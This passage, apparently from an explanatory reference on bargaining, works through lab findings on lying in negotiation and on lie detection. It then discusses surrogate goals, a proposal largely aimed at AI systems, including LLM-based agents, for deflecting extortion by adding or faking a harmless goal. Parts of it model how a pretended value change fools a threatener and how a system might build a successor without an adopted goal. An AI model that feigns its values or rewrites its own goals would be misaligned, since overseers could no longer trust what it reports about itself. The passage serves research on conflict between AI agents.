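| **True** | 250 | 550 | 400 |
| **As selfish deceivers reported them** | 446 | 270 | 391 |
| **As prosocial deceivers reported them** | 365 | 296 | 453 |

Both the selfish and the prosocial deceivers made option 2, which was worst for them, look bad. On average, the selfish deceivers steered the other negotiator towards the option that was best for themselves, while the prosocial ones steered him towards the equal option. Among the prosocial deceivers, however, 14 made their own best option look most attractive and 12 did this for the equal one.

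The 78% figure probably overstates how readily people would lie in earnest. The instructions openly offered participants the chance to change the figures, and all of them received €2 for taking part. Participants were also lying about the other person's payoffs, whereas a target who wants to mislead a threatener usually has to lie about her own values.

### Understating what something is worth

People lied about their own values in another of Koning's experiments, in which two people divided 100 chips. The allocator proposed a division, and if the recipient rejected it, both got nothing. Each participant learned that a chip was worth 8 cents to them and 4 cents to the other person, who didn't know about the 8 cents. Participants could then say a chip was worth anything from 2 to 10 cents to them.

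| Share who gave a false value | Allocators | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 81% | 95% |
| **Prosocial** | 65% | 64% |

Selfish recipients lied the most. On average, they claimed that a chip was worth 3.1 cents to them, while prosocial recipients claimed 5.7 cents.

The lie makes sense if the allocator wants both to earn the same amount of money. If he knows the truth, he gives the recipient 33 chips, which are worth €2.64 to her. If she convinces him that a chip is worth only 3 cents to her, he gives her 57, which are really worth €4.56. People who care about equal earnings are vulnerable to this lie, though it would gain her nothing under the Nash solution. An extortionist is unlikely to care about equal earnings, so his target can't count on such a lie working.

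In an earlier experiment, Koning and three colleagues varied how much each side would lose if the recipient refused. Recipients lied more often when refusing would hurt them a lot and the allocator little. Power made no such difference to how often allocators lied, perhaps because an allocator who fears rejection can offer a bit more instead. Much like the weak recipient, a target facing a threat can't change the terms and stands to lose a great deal by refusing, so we should expect her to lie readily.

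Bargainers also lie about how much there is to divide and how well they would do without a deal. Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000), in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, told only one side the true size of the sum. According to Koning, people who knew the sum understated it, which made their low offers look generous. Those who lied about what they would get if talks failed earned more than those who disclosed it truthfully. Alice tells this second kind of lie when she says Bob's threat would hardly hurt her.

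Much of the earlier research recorded only whether a negotiator had lied. In *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception*, Schweitzer, DeChurch and Gibson (2005) introduced a way to also measure how large the lies were. Size matters because a small lie, like Bob's, may not lower a threatener's demand at all.

### Can the other side tell?

People are bad at recognising lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of truthful statements for lies. All of them judged strangers on the spot, without training or equipment.

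Suppose that Bob judges Alice about this well. He thinks the harm to her is equally likely to be 100 or 20, and she would claim 20 in either case. If she seems to be lying, he should raise the probability of 100 from 0.5 to about 0.55, and if she seems honest he should lower it to about 0.46. Since he demands 100 whenever the probability is above 3/11, he makes the same demand either way. A similar calculation shows that her manner affects his demand only if he started with a probability between about 0.24 and 0.30. (These calculations are not Bond and DePaulo's.)

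Bond and DePaulo also found that people look deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. So if Alice's harm really is only 20 and she is desperate for Bob to believe her, her desperation may make her seem to be lying. Judges were better at detecting lies they could hear than lies they could only see. They also tended to think that people they dealt with directly were honest, which may help a liar who negotiates in person.

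*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) distinguishes two explanations for people's poor results at detecting lies. They may rely on the wrong signs, or liars may give off few reliable ones. Training could help in the first case, but in the second a threatener would do better to put the target in a position where a liar has to behave differently from an honest person.

Negotiators can try to limit deception by asking direct questions. *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) reported two experiments on this, one with 80 participants and the other with 74 pairs of negotiators. Direct questions reduced deception in the first. In the second, they were particularly effective at preventing people from misleading by omission, but they may have increased outright lies. A negotiator who could otherwise have kept quiet must either admit the truth or deny it, and some deny it. People recognise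 fewer than half of the lies they hear, so the questioner may believe a false answer.

Gratch and colleagues suggest a better test for false preferences. In their example, the man can reverse the woman's proposal, so that he takes the apples and she takes the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she wouldn't mind. But she was lying, and the reversed deal is worth nothing to her instead of $30, so she will probably object. The ranger's counter-policy relied on the same idea. If a target claims to value two possessions equally, an extortionist could test her by moving his threat from one to the other and seeing whether she becomes more willing to pay.

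### When the lie comes out

Readers in the fruit experiment trusted the liar as much as the honest partner because nobody told them about the lie. If they had found out, they would probably have judged her severely. Bond and DePaulo argue that people apply a double standard, treating their own lies as practical necessities and other people's as signs of bad character. They cite a survey in which students rated being a liar the least desirable of 555 personality traits. Gratch and colleagues add that people who pretend to have better offers elsewhere often leave the other side feeling abused, and may lose future deals with them.

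How much a liar loses depends on what the victim does next. Koning argues that people use both deceit and their reactions to it as means to their goals. A victim who still wants the deal may therefore complain but keep negotiating, while one with other options has less to lose by walking away.

In the employment example, the recruit's lie raises her total from 70 to 85. If the employer discovers the lie and withdraws the job, she gets nothing. The lie then raises her expected total only if the probability of discovery is below 15/85, or about 18%. If he instead returned to an even split of the pay, she would lose nothing by lying.

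Alice has less to lose from being caught than the recruit does if Bob is a stranger. Suppose the harm to her would be 100, she claims it would be only 20, and Bob discovers the truth. He demands 100, as he would have if she had been honest. Being caught leaves her worse off than honesty would have only if he punishes her for the lie itself, or if he will threaten her again and won't believe her next time.

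Apart from one set of experiments on the power to punish, none of this research put participants under a real threat. In the bargaining experiments, the worst outcome was usually that the two sides reached no deal, and most participants were strangers who met once, for small sums or none. These conditions probably affect how often people lie. Van Beest and colleagues (2011) cite research in which deception increased when the stakes were high, negotiators expected competition, the other side was a stranger, or the other side lacked information. All four conditions apply to most kidnappings, so laboratory figures may understate how often a hostage's family would lie. They are a weaker guide to whether the kidnapper would believe the lie, since he has much more reason to be suspicious than a student dividing chips in an experiment.

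The experiments on the power to punish come closest to testing threats. In *Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation*, De Dreu, Giebels and Van de Vliert varied how severely negotiators could punish each other. They predicted that cooperative negotiators would trust each other less, and share less information about their preferences and priorities, when they could punish each other more severely. The paper's subtitle, "The disruptive effects of punitive capability", indicates that the results went in that direction. If the same is true of extortion, a threatener who shows his power to do harm also gives honest people a reason to stop telling him what they value.

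## A surrogate goal, real or pretended

When Bob threatened Alice's boat because he wrongly thought she valued it most, his mistake spared her violin. A target can't count on a threatener to make such a mistake, but she could try to give him something harmless to threaten. Baumann proposed that she do this by really coming to care about the harmless thing. Pretending to care would be better for her if Bob believed it, so he has reason to doubt her even when she is sincere.

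### The platinum sphere

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She therefore changes her utility function from U to U + V, where V gives great weight to preventing platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the new goal makes no difference to her life until somebody threatens her. She hopes that Bob will then threaten to make a sphere rather than to kill her. She may still pay, because she now dreads the sphere, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she will still be alive.

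The change protects Alice from harm if Bob carries out his threat, but it doesn't protect her money. Baumann thinks the loss of money needs a separate solution. He also advises choosing a surrogate goal unrelated to the original one, so that Bob can't attack both with a single act. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, killing her would violate both goals.

Baumann doubts that people can deliberately change their values in this way, and is mainly thinking of advanced AI systems. His closest human example is the anger many people feel when someone burns a flag or a holy book. This anger might draw attacks away from the country or religion itself. He calls the comparison debatable and presumes nobody planned the anger.

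According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems. Baumann published it in 2017 and coined the name. The broader idea of changing one's preferences to get a better result is older. A research agenda on cooperation and conflict from the Effective Altruism Foundation traces it to a 1990 work on the prisoner's dilemma by Raub, who called it "preference adaptation".

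### Whether Alice would keep the goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, independently thought of a similar device. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* discusses how to keep an AI system far from outcomes worse than human extinction. A system that represented human values exactly would also contain a description of whatever violates them most. An extortionist could threaten to bring that about, and the system itself would pursue it if an error reversed the sign of its goals. The article therefore considers adding a term to the system's goals that makes the appearance of a certain meaningless code on a piece of paper the worst possible event. Extortionists would then threaten to write the code, and a system with reversed goals would fill the universe with harmless slips of paper.

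The article then argues that this wouldn't work, because the resulting utility function is not reflectively consistent: an agent that had it would have a reason to change it. The system would realise that the code was likely to appear only because the system hated it so much, and that it could best prevent this by building a successor without the hatred. Alice is in the same position. Once she dreads the sphere, she can see that nobody would make one except to threaten her, so she would like to stop dreading it, or at least to become someone Bob can't threaten with it.

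She might also protect the sphere with another surrogate goal, and protect that goal with yet another. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda warns that this could be expensive, because a threatener must prefer threatening each new goal to threatening the one before. If each change raised Bob's demand by 10, five changes would raise it from 100 to 150.

Baumann replies that Alice could come to value keeping her new utility function for its own sake, though he isn't sure how to arrange this. Making further changes impossible might prevent her from making a good one later. He thinks the difficulty disappears for an agent that uses updateless decision theory, choosing the best overall policy in advance and following it in each situation. Such an agent keeps its original values but takes threats against the sphere seriously because doing so is part of the best policy.

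Arbital suggests fixing this by choosing an event that would sometimes happen anyway and is easy to prevent. The agent would then have a reason to keep caring about it that didn't depend on extortionists. Such an event is somewhat less convenient than the sphere, which Baumann chose because it would never turn up. But other people could watch the agent taking trouble to prevent the event, a further advantage that neither piece mentions.

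### Four combinations

The numbers in this and the next four subsections are original to this reference. Suppose Alice would pay up to 100 to stop Bob's original threat and, after a real change in her values, up to 110 to prevent the sphere. Carrying out either threat costs Bob 10. As before, he has committed to carrying out the threat if she refuses, she knows this, and she pays when the demand equals the harm. The table shows her losses according to the values she had before any change.

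| | Bob believes that she has changed | Bob does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice has really changed** | He threatens the sphere and demands 110. She pays. If he made the sphere anyway, it would do her no harm. | He threatens her life and demands 100. She pays. If he carried out the threat, she would lose 100. |
| **Alice is pretending** | He threatens the sphere and demands 110. She refuses, he makes it and loses 10, and she loses nothing. | He threatens her life and demands 100. She pays. If he carried out the threat, she would lose 100. |

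Whether Alice has really changed matters only if Bob believes her. In that case, she loses 110 if the change is real and nothing if she is pretending. So for Bob's purposes, the change is real if she gives in when he threatens the sphere. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* accordingly defines the required policy without reference to feelings. The target must be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against the original goal.

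A change can also be incomplete. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI agent might be less inclined to give in to a surrogate threat if it knows that the threat would do its user no real harm. An agent that gave in to all the original threats but only half the surrogate ones would be partly a modifier and partly a pretender, and Bob would have to allow for that too.

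Baumann claims that if Bob mistakes a real change for a ruse, Alice is no worse off than if she had never changed. The table supports this. Her new utility function still contains the old one, so she reacts to the threat against her life as she would have before, and pays 100. But this assumes that Bob ignores the surrogate goal and that the change only added a goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues consider a different version, in which the agent also becomes less willing to give in to threats against the original goal, which gives threateners a reason to target the surrogate instead. They warn that this could go wrong if a threatener overlooked the surrogate. Suppose Bob didn't believe Alice had a surrogate goal, so he threatened her life and demanded only 60. The original Alice would pay. A modified Alice who had bound herself to refuse would lose 100, so Bob's disbelief would leave her 40 worse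 off.

### How sure Bob has to be

Bob usually has some doubt, so let r be the probability he gives to the change being real. If he threatens Alice's life and demands 100, she pays whether or not she has changed. If he threatens the sphere and demands 110, he gets the money with probability r, and otherwise he has to make the sphere at a cost of 10. On average he gets

110r − 10(1 − r) = 120r − 10.

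This exceeds 100 only if r is above 11/12, or about 0.92. Bob has to be much surer here than in the first example, where the threshold was 3/11, because he gives up a certain 100 for the chance of 10 more.

Alice could make Bob more willing to threaten her with the sphere by dreading it more. If she would pay up to s to prevent it, Bob makes the threat when r, his probability that she has changed, is greater than 110/(s + 10). If she cares equally about both goals, the natural value of s is 100, and r would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. At s = 210, he only needs to think it more likely than not that she has changed, but then she pays more than twice as much as before.

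Even a sincere Alice would find it hard to convince Bob. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, notes that people infer an agent's values largely from what it does. Alice sees a doctor and looks before she crosses the road, so nobody doubts that she wants to live. But she never has to act on a good surrogate goal, so Bob can't tell from what she does whether she dreads platinum spheres or has never thought about them. She could spend money guarding against spheres to prove her sincerity, but this would be a waste by her original values.

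A threatener may also judge Alice by what he knows of people in general. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives the example of a fight in which someone claims to mind a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. His opponent has never studied him, but knows that people hate being punched in the face, and so punches him there. If many people shared the surrogate goal, the claim would be easier to believe, but one person can't make that happen alone.

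### Why pretenders multiply

Suppose 100 of Bob's targets claim to dread the sphere, and 95 of them really do. He knows the proportion but can't tell which targets are sincere. Since r is 0.95, he threatens all of them with the sphere and collects an average of 104. The 95 sincere targets lose 110 each, while the 5 pretenders refuse and lose nothing. Targets who made no such claim pay 100 each to stay alive, and would do better to pretend.

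As more of them do, r falls. Bob keeps threatening the sphere while there are 8 pretenders, but when a ninth joins them, r is 95/104, just below 11/12. He then goes back to threatening everybody's life and collects 100 from each target. The pretenders lose their advantage, and the sincere targets lose whatever protection they had. A target deciding whether to change won't do it for the money, because a real change costs her 10 if Bob believes it and brings her nothing if he doesn't.

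Bob loses from this too. If he could tell who was sincere, he would collect 110 from each sincere target and 100 from each of the others. He might therefore want a reliable way to check a target's values. A target might want one too, but only until she has changed. After that, she would rather pay 100 for her life than 110 to prevent the sphere, so she hopes Bob will take her for a pretender. Baumann similarly argues that Alice has a strong incentive to keep a new surrogate goal secret, and concludes that she can announce the change more easily before she makes it.

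Bob therefore can't rely on a target's own claim that she dreads the platinum sphere. A pretender wants him to believe it, while a target who really dreads the sphere wants him to doubt it, so someone who keeps telling him about her dread is behaving more like a pretender. Announcing the change in advance gets around the sincere target's reluctance to speak, but a pretender can make the same announcement.

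Unlike the poacher, who profited every day that he imitated another type, Alice can't benefit from pretending without revealing it. She saves money only when Bob threatens the sphere and she refuses to pay, and her refusal shows that she was pretending. If Bob comes back the next year, he will threaten her life. She could keep up the pretence only by paying him 110, which is more than she would have paid without it. Pretending is therefore most attractive to a target who expects to meet each threatener only once, provided that threateners don't share what they learn.

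### What a real change gains

So far, a sincere Alice has only lost money, because she always pays and Bob never has to carry out his threat. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, surrogate goals help when the target doesn't give in to a threat and the threatener carries it out. This can happen because each side expects the other to yield, or because the target can't pay in time.

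Suppose that one time in five something goes wrong and Bob carries out his threat, whichever threat he has made. An unmodified Alice loses 100 in every case, either in money or in harm. A sincere modifier whom Bob believes pays 110 four times in five and the rest of the time loses nothing by her original values, so her average loss is

4/5 × 110 = 88.

The change saves her 12. It is worth making when threats go wrong more than one time in eleven. Bob's threshold remains 11/12, because failures affect both threats in the same way.

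If Alice dreads the sphere more, Bob needs less convincing, but the change is worthwhile for her only if threats go wrong more often.

| Most she would pay to prevent the sphere | Bob threatens it if r is above | She gains if threats go wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|
| **101** | 99.1% | 1.0% |
| **110** | 91.7% | 9.1% |
| **150** | 68.8% | 33.3% |
| **210** | 50.0% | 52.4% |

The figures in the last column assume that Bob believes Alice enough to threaten the sphere, and that she could pay a sum equal to the harm. A surrogate goal would be worth much more to someone who could lose far more than she could pay. If Alice's death were as bad for her as losing 1,000 but she had only 100 to give, she would lose 50 on average even with one failure in twenty, and deflecting the threat would prevent all of that loss. Bob couldn't get a larger payment by threatening the sphere, so he would need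 some other reason to prefer it, such as that making spheres is legal.

A pretender whom Bob believes still does better than a sincere modifier, since she loses nothing even if something goes wrong. She would therefore spend up to 100 on convincing him, while a sincere Alice would spend no more than 12 if one threat in five went wrong. A display that costs the pretender and the sincere Alice the same can't show Bob who is sincere, because a pretender would pay for any display that a sincere Alice would.

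### When Bob sees through it

If Bob discovers that Alice is only pretending to have a surrogate goal, his mildest response is to threaten her life after all. She is then no worse off than if she had been honest, as when he caught her understating a harm, though her lost credibility may hurt her if she later adopts a surrogate goal for real.

Bob may also threaten both goals, and he doesn't need to be sure of anything to do this. Suppose that carrying out both threats costs him 20 and that the harms add up, so that a sincere Alice would pay up to 210 to avoid them. A pretender would pay only 100. If Bob demands 210, he gets on average

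210r − 20(1 − r) = 230r − 20,

which exceeds 100 when r is above 12/23, or about 0.52. At such values of r it also exceeds what he would get by threatening the sphere alone. A sincere Alice now pays 210, and if something goes wrong she dies as well. This is an exception to Baumann's claim that disbelief leaves her no worse off. If Bob puts r at 0.6, he doubts her too much to threaten only the sphere but believes her enough to add it to the threat against her life.

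If Alice has only 110, Bob can't demand more by adding a threat to her life to the sphere threat, and he would have to spend another 10 whenever she refused. So he makes only the sphere threat, provided that r is above 11/12.

Baumann foresaw the double threat and observed that caring more about the surrogate goal than the original one doesn't prevent it, because Bob may want to make his threat as large as possible. He suggested that the harm should grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob could raise the stakes by threatening a larger one. If doubling the sphere doubled both the harm and the cost of making it, a sincere Alice would pay 220 to prevent a double sphere, so Bob would rather threaten that than a single sphere and her life. But he could also threaten a triple sphere and demand 330. Alice's life would be safer, but she would lose much more money unless something limited his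 demand.

Bob's harshest response is to punish the attempt. Suppose he detects a pretence with probability z, and then inflicts an extra harm F on Alice as well as taking 100 from her. If she isn't caught, she loses nothing. Pretending is a bad idea for her when z(100 + F) is greater than 100, that is, when

F > 100(1 − z)/z.

F has to exceed 100 if Bob catches half of all pretenders, but 25 is enough if he catches four in five. Inflicting this harm would leave Bob worse off, so he would do it mainly to discourage other targets from pretending. He would also have to harm something Alice originally cared about, since someone who is considering pretending to fear spheres does not actually fear them.

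If Bob punishes pretenders, he will sometimes punish a sincere Alice by mistake. She then loses 100 + F, rather than the 100 she would have lost without adopting the surrogate goal. Baumann's claim therefore holds if the threatener ignores what he takes to be a ruse, but not if he punishes it.

### Threatener-neutrality

Baumann classifies a change in the target's values by its effect on people who might threaten her. The change is threatener-friendly if it makes threats more profitable, threatener-hostile if it makes them less profitable, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. He argues that a surrogate goal should be as close to neutral as possible.

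He argues against a hostile change because threateners would have a reason to punish it, and would direct the punishment at Alice's original goal, since only that could deter her before she changed. He doesn't consider this argument decisive, and allows that a firm commitment never to give in might prove a valuable defence. But he suggests adopting a surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for later hostile moves will fall on the surrogate.

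By this standard a successful pretence is very hostile, because Bob loses 10 instead of gaining 100. A real change is slightly friendly if he believes in it, because he then gains 110. So Bob has a reason to punish Alice if her public announcement is false and to welcome it if it is true.

A friendly change is undesirable because it helps extortionists acquire resources, and because threats on the whole destroy more than they transfer. An exactly neutral change has a different problem. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that if an agent cares equally about both goals, the threatener is indifferent between them and might still target the original. DiGiovanni therefore describes a surrogate goal as one the agent cares about slightly more. DiGiovanni adds that if threateners aren't certain of the change, the target can compensate them for the risk by conceding to surrogate threats that take fewer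 resources to carry out. The extra 10 that Alice would pay to prevent the sphere serves a similar purpose.

It is also hard to keep a change neutral as circumstances shift. Advances in mining could make platinum spheres easy to produce, or other industries might use up all the platinum. The difficulty of making a threat also differs from one threatener to another. Baumann recommends a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten whenever the original goal does, or even a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for each situation.

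Alice's surrogate goal may not deflect threats if other people care about her original goal. Suppose her brother would pay 30 to keep her alive but doesn't care about spheres. Bob can now collect 130 from the two of them by threatening her life, so he prefers that to threatening the sphere even if he is certain that she has changed. If her brother adopts an unrelated surrogate goal, Bob still needs two separate threats to reach them both through their surrogate goals. Baumann proposes that everybody choose surrogate goals that overlap in the same way as their original goals, so that any threat against the whole family has a harmless equivalent. He admits that coordinating this among so many people would be very hard.

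A harmless substitute also lacks the practical effects of the original act. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that a punch may knock a person unconscious and end the fight, while a tap on the chest will not. Similarly, killing Alice might allow Bob to take her money or prevent her from identifying him. If he values those results for themselves, making a sphere is a poor substitute for killing her.

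Baumann briefly considers a bolder version, in which carrying out the surrogate threat would do good by the target's original values. For example, Alice might come to dread somebody building a hospital, so that carrying out the threat would mean building one. But she would have to avoid opposing hospitals when nobody was threatening her, perhaps by having the dread take effect only in response to a threat. She would then need a reliable way to tell threats from offers of trade, which Baumann considers difficult in itself.

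### Uncertainty and private information

In two short papers from 2019, Baumann set pretence aside and asked what happens when the two sides know the change is real but can't be sure how attractive each threat is. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, represents the threatener's estimates of how vulnerable the original and surrogate goals are by two random quantities, Xᵢ and Xₛ. He threatens the surrogate only if

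E[u(Xₛ)] > E[u(Xᵢ)],

where u(x) is his own utility from threatening a goal with vulnerability x, and E stands for the average over his uncertainty.

If u is linear, the surrogate only needs to be the more vulnerable goal on average. But Bob knows quite well how much people want to live and has little idea how much someone might dread a sphere. If he is risk-averse, Alice must be much more vulnerable to the sphere to make up for his uncertainty. One of Baumann's examples uses u(x) = 1 − 1/x, which suits a threatener who would do very badly against an invulnerable target and gain little from an extremely vulnerable one.

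Suppose such a threatener knows exactly how vulnerable the original goal is, but his estimate of the surrogate's vulnerability is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, he will prefer to threaten the surrogate only if it is on average more than e (about 2.7) times as vulnerable as the original. A threatener who enjoyed risk could prefer the surrogate even if it were somewhat less vulnerable on average.

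In Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, the threatener knows something that the target doesn't, namely what each threat would cost him to carry out. He might even gain from doing so, for instance by strengthening his reputation. Call his payoff from carrying out the original threat θₒ and his payoff from carrying out the surrogate threat θₛ. The target fully convinces him that the change is real, and he threatens whichever goal gives him the higher payoff. If the original threat would do her harm T and he carries out threats with probability p, the surrogate goal improves her position by

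p × T × P(θₛ > θₒ),

where the last factor is the probability that he prefers the surrogate.

But whenever he prefers it, he also has less to lose if bargaining fails. Under the Nash solution, this costs her half of the difference between θₛ and θₒ, multiplied by a number α between 0 and 1 that measures how credible the threat is. Her average bargaining loss is therefore

α/2 × E[max(θₛ − θₒ, 0)].

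In Baumann's example, θₛ and θₒ are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the average of θₛ is higher by μ, which measures how threatener-friendly the surrogate is. The threatener chooses the surrogate with probability Φ(μ/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The average in the loss formula is μΦ(μ/√2) + e^(−μ²/4)/√π.

To apply these formulas to Alice, we suppose that T is 100, Bob carries out one threat in ten, and α is 1. We also set the standard deviation of each payoff to 10, which makes the amounts ten times as large as in Baumann's example.

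| How much cheaper the sphere is on average | Probability that Bob threatens it | Alice's gain | Her bargaining loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−10 (it costs more)** | 24% | 2.40 | 1.00 | +1.40 |
| **0** | 50% | 5.00 | 2.82 | +2.18 |
| **10** | 76% | 7.60 | 6.00 | +1.60 |
| **20** | 92% | 9.21 | 10.25 | −1.04 |

Without private information, Alice could attract every threat to the sphere by making it very slightly cheaper than the original threat. Here she would have to make it about 20 cheaper to attract nine threats in ten, which would leave her worse off than having no surrogate goal. She does best with a surrogate that is close to neutral, though it fails to protect her nearly half the time. Baumann concludes that, in general, a target can't both make the bargaining loss arbitrarily small and be confident that threats will go to the surrogate.

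The balance between Alice's gains and her bargaining losses depends mainly on how bad the original threat is. If T were 1,000 instead of 100, her gains would be ten times as large and her losses would stay the same. Making the sphere 20 cheaper would then leave her about 82 better off, compared with about 47 for a surrogate that was neutral on average.

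## Telling real values from imitated ones

A surrogate goal protects Alice only if Bob is at least 11/12 sure that she really holds it, and he can't take her word for it because a pretender would say the same. Anyone looking for an honest business partner has a similar problem. The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that even a selfish person might want a conscience. A blush may give away a lie, but people are more willing to trust someone who they know blushes when lying.

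### Honest people and their imitators

*道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野 2021), a Japanese review of Frank's paper, rebuilds the model with explicit numbers. Honest people never cheat a partner, and everyone else always does. Two people can form a joint venture only once, so nobody can punish a cheat afterwards. The table shows what the person named on the left gets.

| | Partner is honest | Partner is dishonest |
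|---|---|---|
| **Honest person** | 3 | 1 |
| **Dishonest person** | 4 | 2 |

They can also choose a limited venture that requires no trust and gives each of them 2.

Everyone gives off a signal, such as a tone of voice or a facial expression, that depends partly on character and partly on chance. Dishonest people imitate the honest signal imperfectly. On a numerical scale, honest people's signals average 3 and range from 1 to 5, while dishonest people's average 2 and range from 0 to 4. A signal above 4 therefore proves that someone is honest. For a signal S that both types can give off, the probability that the person is honest is

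P = h f_H(S) / [h f_H(S) + (1 − h) f_D(S)],

where h is the share of honest people in the population, and f_H and f_D measure how common the signal is among honest and dishonest people. At 2.5 it is equally common in both groups, so it tells an observer nothing and P equals h.

Reading another person's signal lowers the reader's payoff by 1/4. An honest person who does this and enters a joint venture gets 3P + (1 − P) − 1/4 on average, which is more than 2 if P is above 5/8. Everyone wants a partner with a high signal, so those with the highest signals choose each other, and people end up with partners whose signals are about as high as their own.

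If almost everyone is dishonest, only the honest people whose signals are above 4, about 11% of them, can safely work together. They get 2.75 each and everyone else gets 2, so honest people earn slightly more on average. In the model, the type that earns more becomes more common, so the share of honest people grows. But if more than 87.5% of people are honest, nobody gives up part of their payoff to check signals, because an honest person who picks a partner without checking gets at least 2.75 anyway. Dishonest people then earn more than honest ones and their share grows, so neither type can drive the other out.

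鵜野 finds that the two types earn the same when the honest share is between 48% and 63%. The probability curves in the review are wrongly scaled, so they don't add up to 1. When we correct them, the two types earn the same at an honest share of about 58%. If looking were free, that share would be about 52%. Honest people gain from the cost of looking because it makes them choosier. Honest people with middling signals lose little by refusing a joint venture that was barely worth entering, while cheats with similar signals lose a partner to exploit.

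Honest people can start to spread in a dishonest population only because nobody can fake a signal above 4. Suppose even the best signal were just 20 times as common among honest people as among cheats. If fewer than 1 person in 13 were honest, the probability P that someone with that signal was honest would be below 5/8, so nobody would pay to check people's signals and honesty would bring no advantage.

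The example also assumes that signals are fairly informative. An observer who treated everyone with a signal above 2.5 as honest would be right about 72% of the time, compared with 54% for the people who judged strangers' statements in the experiments described earlier. Long acquaintance may reveal more about someone's character than a single statement.

Frank's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on these signals. Guha and Guha (2012), in *The Persistence of Goodness*, describe another evolutionary model in which some good behaviour survives without legal penalties, reputations or repeated dealings. But people may also get better at spotting cheats while cheats get better at deceiving them. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* notes Frank's later argument that people evolve to scrutinise others more closely when cheats do them more harm, and suggests that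 cheats may similarly put more effort into manipulation when they gain more from cheating.

### From trust to threats

Frank's model covers trust but not threats, to which his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* is more relevant. Collins (2012), summarising the book in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, writes that guilt can stop people from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when punishing leaves them worse off. Anger can therefore make a threat believable, so a threatener who isn't angry has a reason to pretend to be.

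Targets who claim a surrogate goal resemble Frank's population in that the more of them are sincere, the more a pretender gains and the less reason Bob has to check. But Frank's honest people want others to recognise their honesty and can choose partners who do. Alice can't choose who threatens her, and once she has really adopted the surrogate goal, she would rather Bob took her for a pretender.

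Suppose Bob tests her sincerity and wants to be at least 11/12 sure that anyone who passes is sincere. If 200 people claim to dread the platinum sphere, half of them are pretending, and the test never rejects anyone who has really changed, then all 100 sincere people pass. At most one in twelve of those who pass can be a pretender, which allows about 9 pretenders. The test must therefore catch at least 10/11 of the pretenders, or about 91%. This calculation and the others in this section are original to this reference unless otherwise stated.

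| Share of claimants who are pretending | Share of pretenders the test must catch |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 18% |
| **25%** | 73% |
| **50%** | 91% |
| **75%** | 97% |
| **90%** | 99% |

Rejecting some sincere people by mistake makes little difference to these figures. If the test rejects one sincere person in five and half of the claimants are pretending, it has to catch 93% of the pretenders instead of 91%. The mistakes matter much more to the sincere people it rejects, because Bob will threaten their lives.

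A test can also discourage people from pretending. If one threat in five goes wrong, as assumed earlier, a sincere Alice whom Bob believes loses 88 on average. A pretender loses 100 if the test catches her and nothing if it doesn't. So if the test catches more than 88% of pretenders and Bob trusts the result, Alice does better to change her values than to pretend she has. A test that caught 89% would be too weak to convince Bob if half the claimants were pretending, but far fewer people would pretend once they knew how good it was.

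Bob has little reason to use such a test. Allowing for the threats that go wrong, he gets an average of 78 by threatening someone's life and 86 by threatening a sincere target with the sphere. He loses 10 if he threatens a pretender with the sphere. Suppose a perfect test reduces his payoff by 2 for each person tested. If sincere people are rare, he would otherwise threaten everyone's life, so the test gains him 8 for each sincere person it finds. Testing is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the claimants are sincere. If nearly all are sincere, he would otherwise threaten everyone with the sphere, so the test gains him 88 for each pretender it finds. Testing is then worthwhile only if more than 1 in 44 are pretending.

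As in Frank's model, a mixture of pretenders and sincere targets can last. If 1 claimant in 44 is pretending and Bob tests 88% of claimants, he gains nothing by testing more or fewer. Pretenders and sincere targets both lose 88 on average, so nobody has a reason to switch. But claims can also remain worthless. If fewer than a quarter of claimants are sincere, Bob tests nobody and threatens everybody's life, and nobody gains by changing. Frank's honest people could escape a similar situation because those with the best signals found each other. A sincere target has no such escape while Bob has to pay for the test, so she might offer to pay for it herself. If she pays 2 and he believes the result, she is still 10 better off.

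### Commitments seen imperfectly

A real change in Alice's values is a commitment, and Bob can rely on it only if he can observe it. The economist Kyle Bagwell pointed out in 1995 that even slightly unreliable observation can undermine a commitment.

Suppose Bob demands 60 from Alice and threatens her with a harm of 100, so her critical risk is 0.6. He can either bluff or commit to carrying out the threat. If he commits, he loses 1 at the outset and another 10 if she refuses. Alice sees a sign of whether he has committed, and the sign is right 99% of the time.

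If Alice is certain that Bob has committed himself, she will dismiss any sign to the contrary as one of the rare errors, and pay. Bob can then bluff and save the 1 that committing would cost him. If she is certain that he is bluffing, she will also dismiss any sign of commitment as an error and refuse to pay, so committing would only cost him money. So when neither side acts at random, the only equilibrium is that he doesn't commit and she doesn't pay. If the sign were perfectly reliable, he would commit and keep 59.

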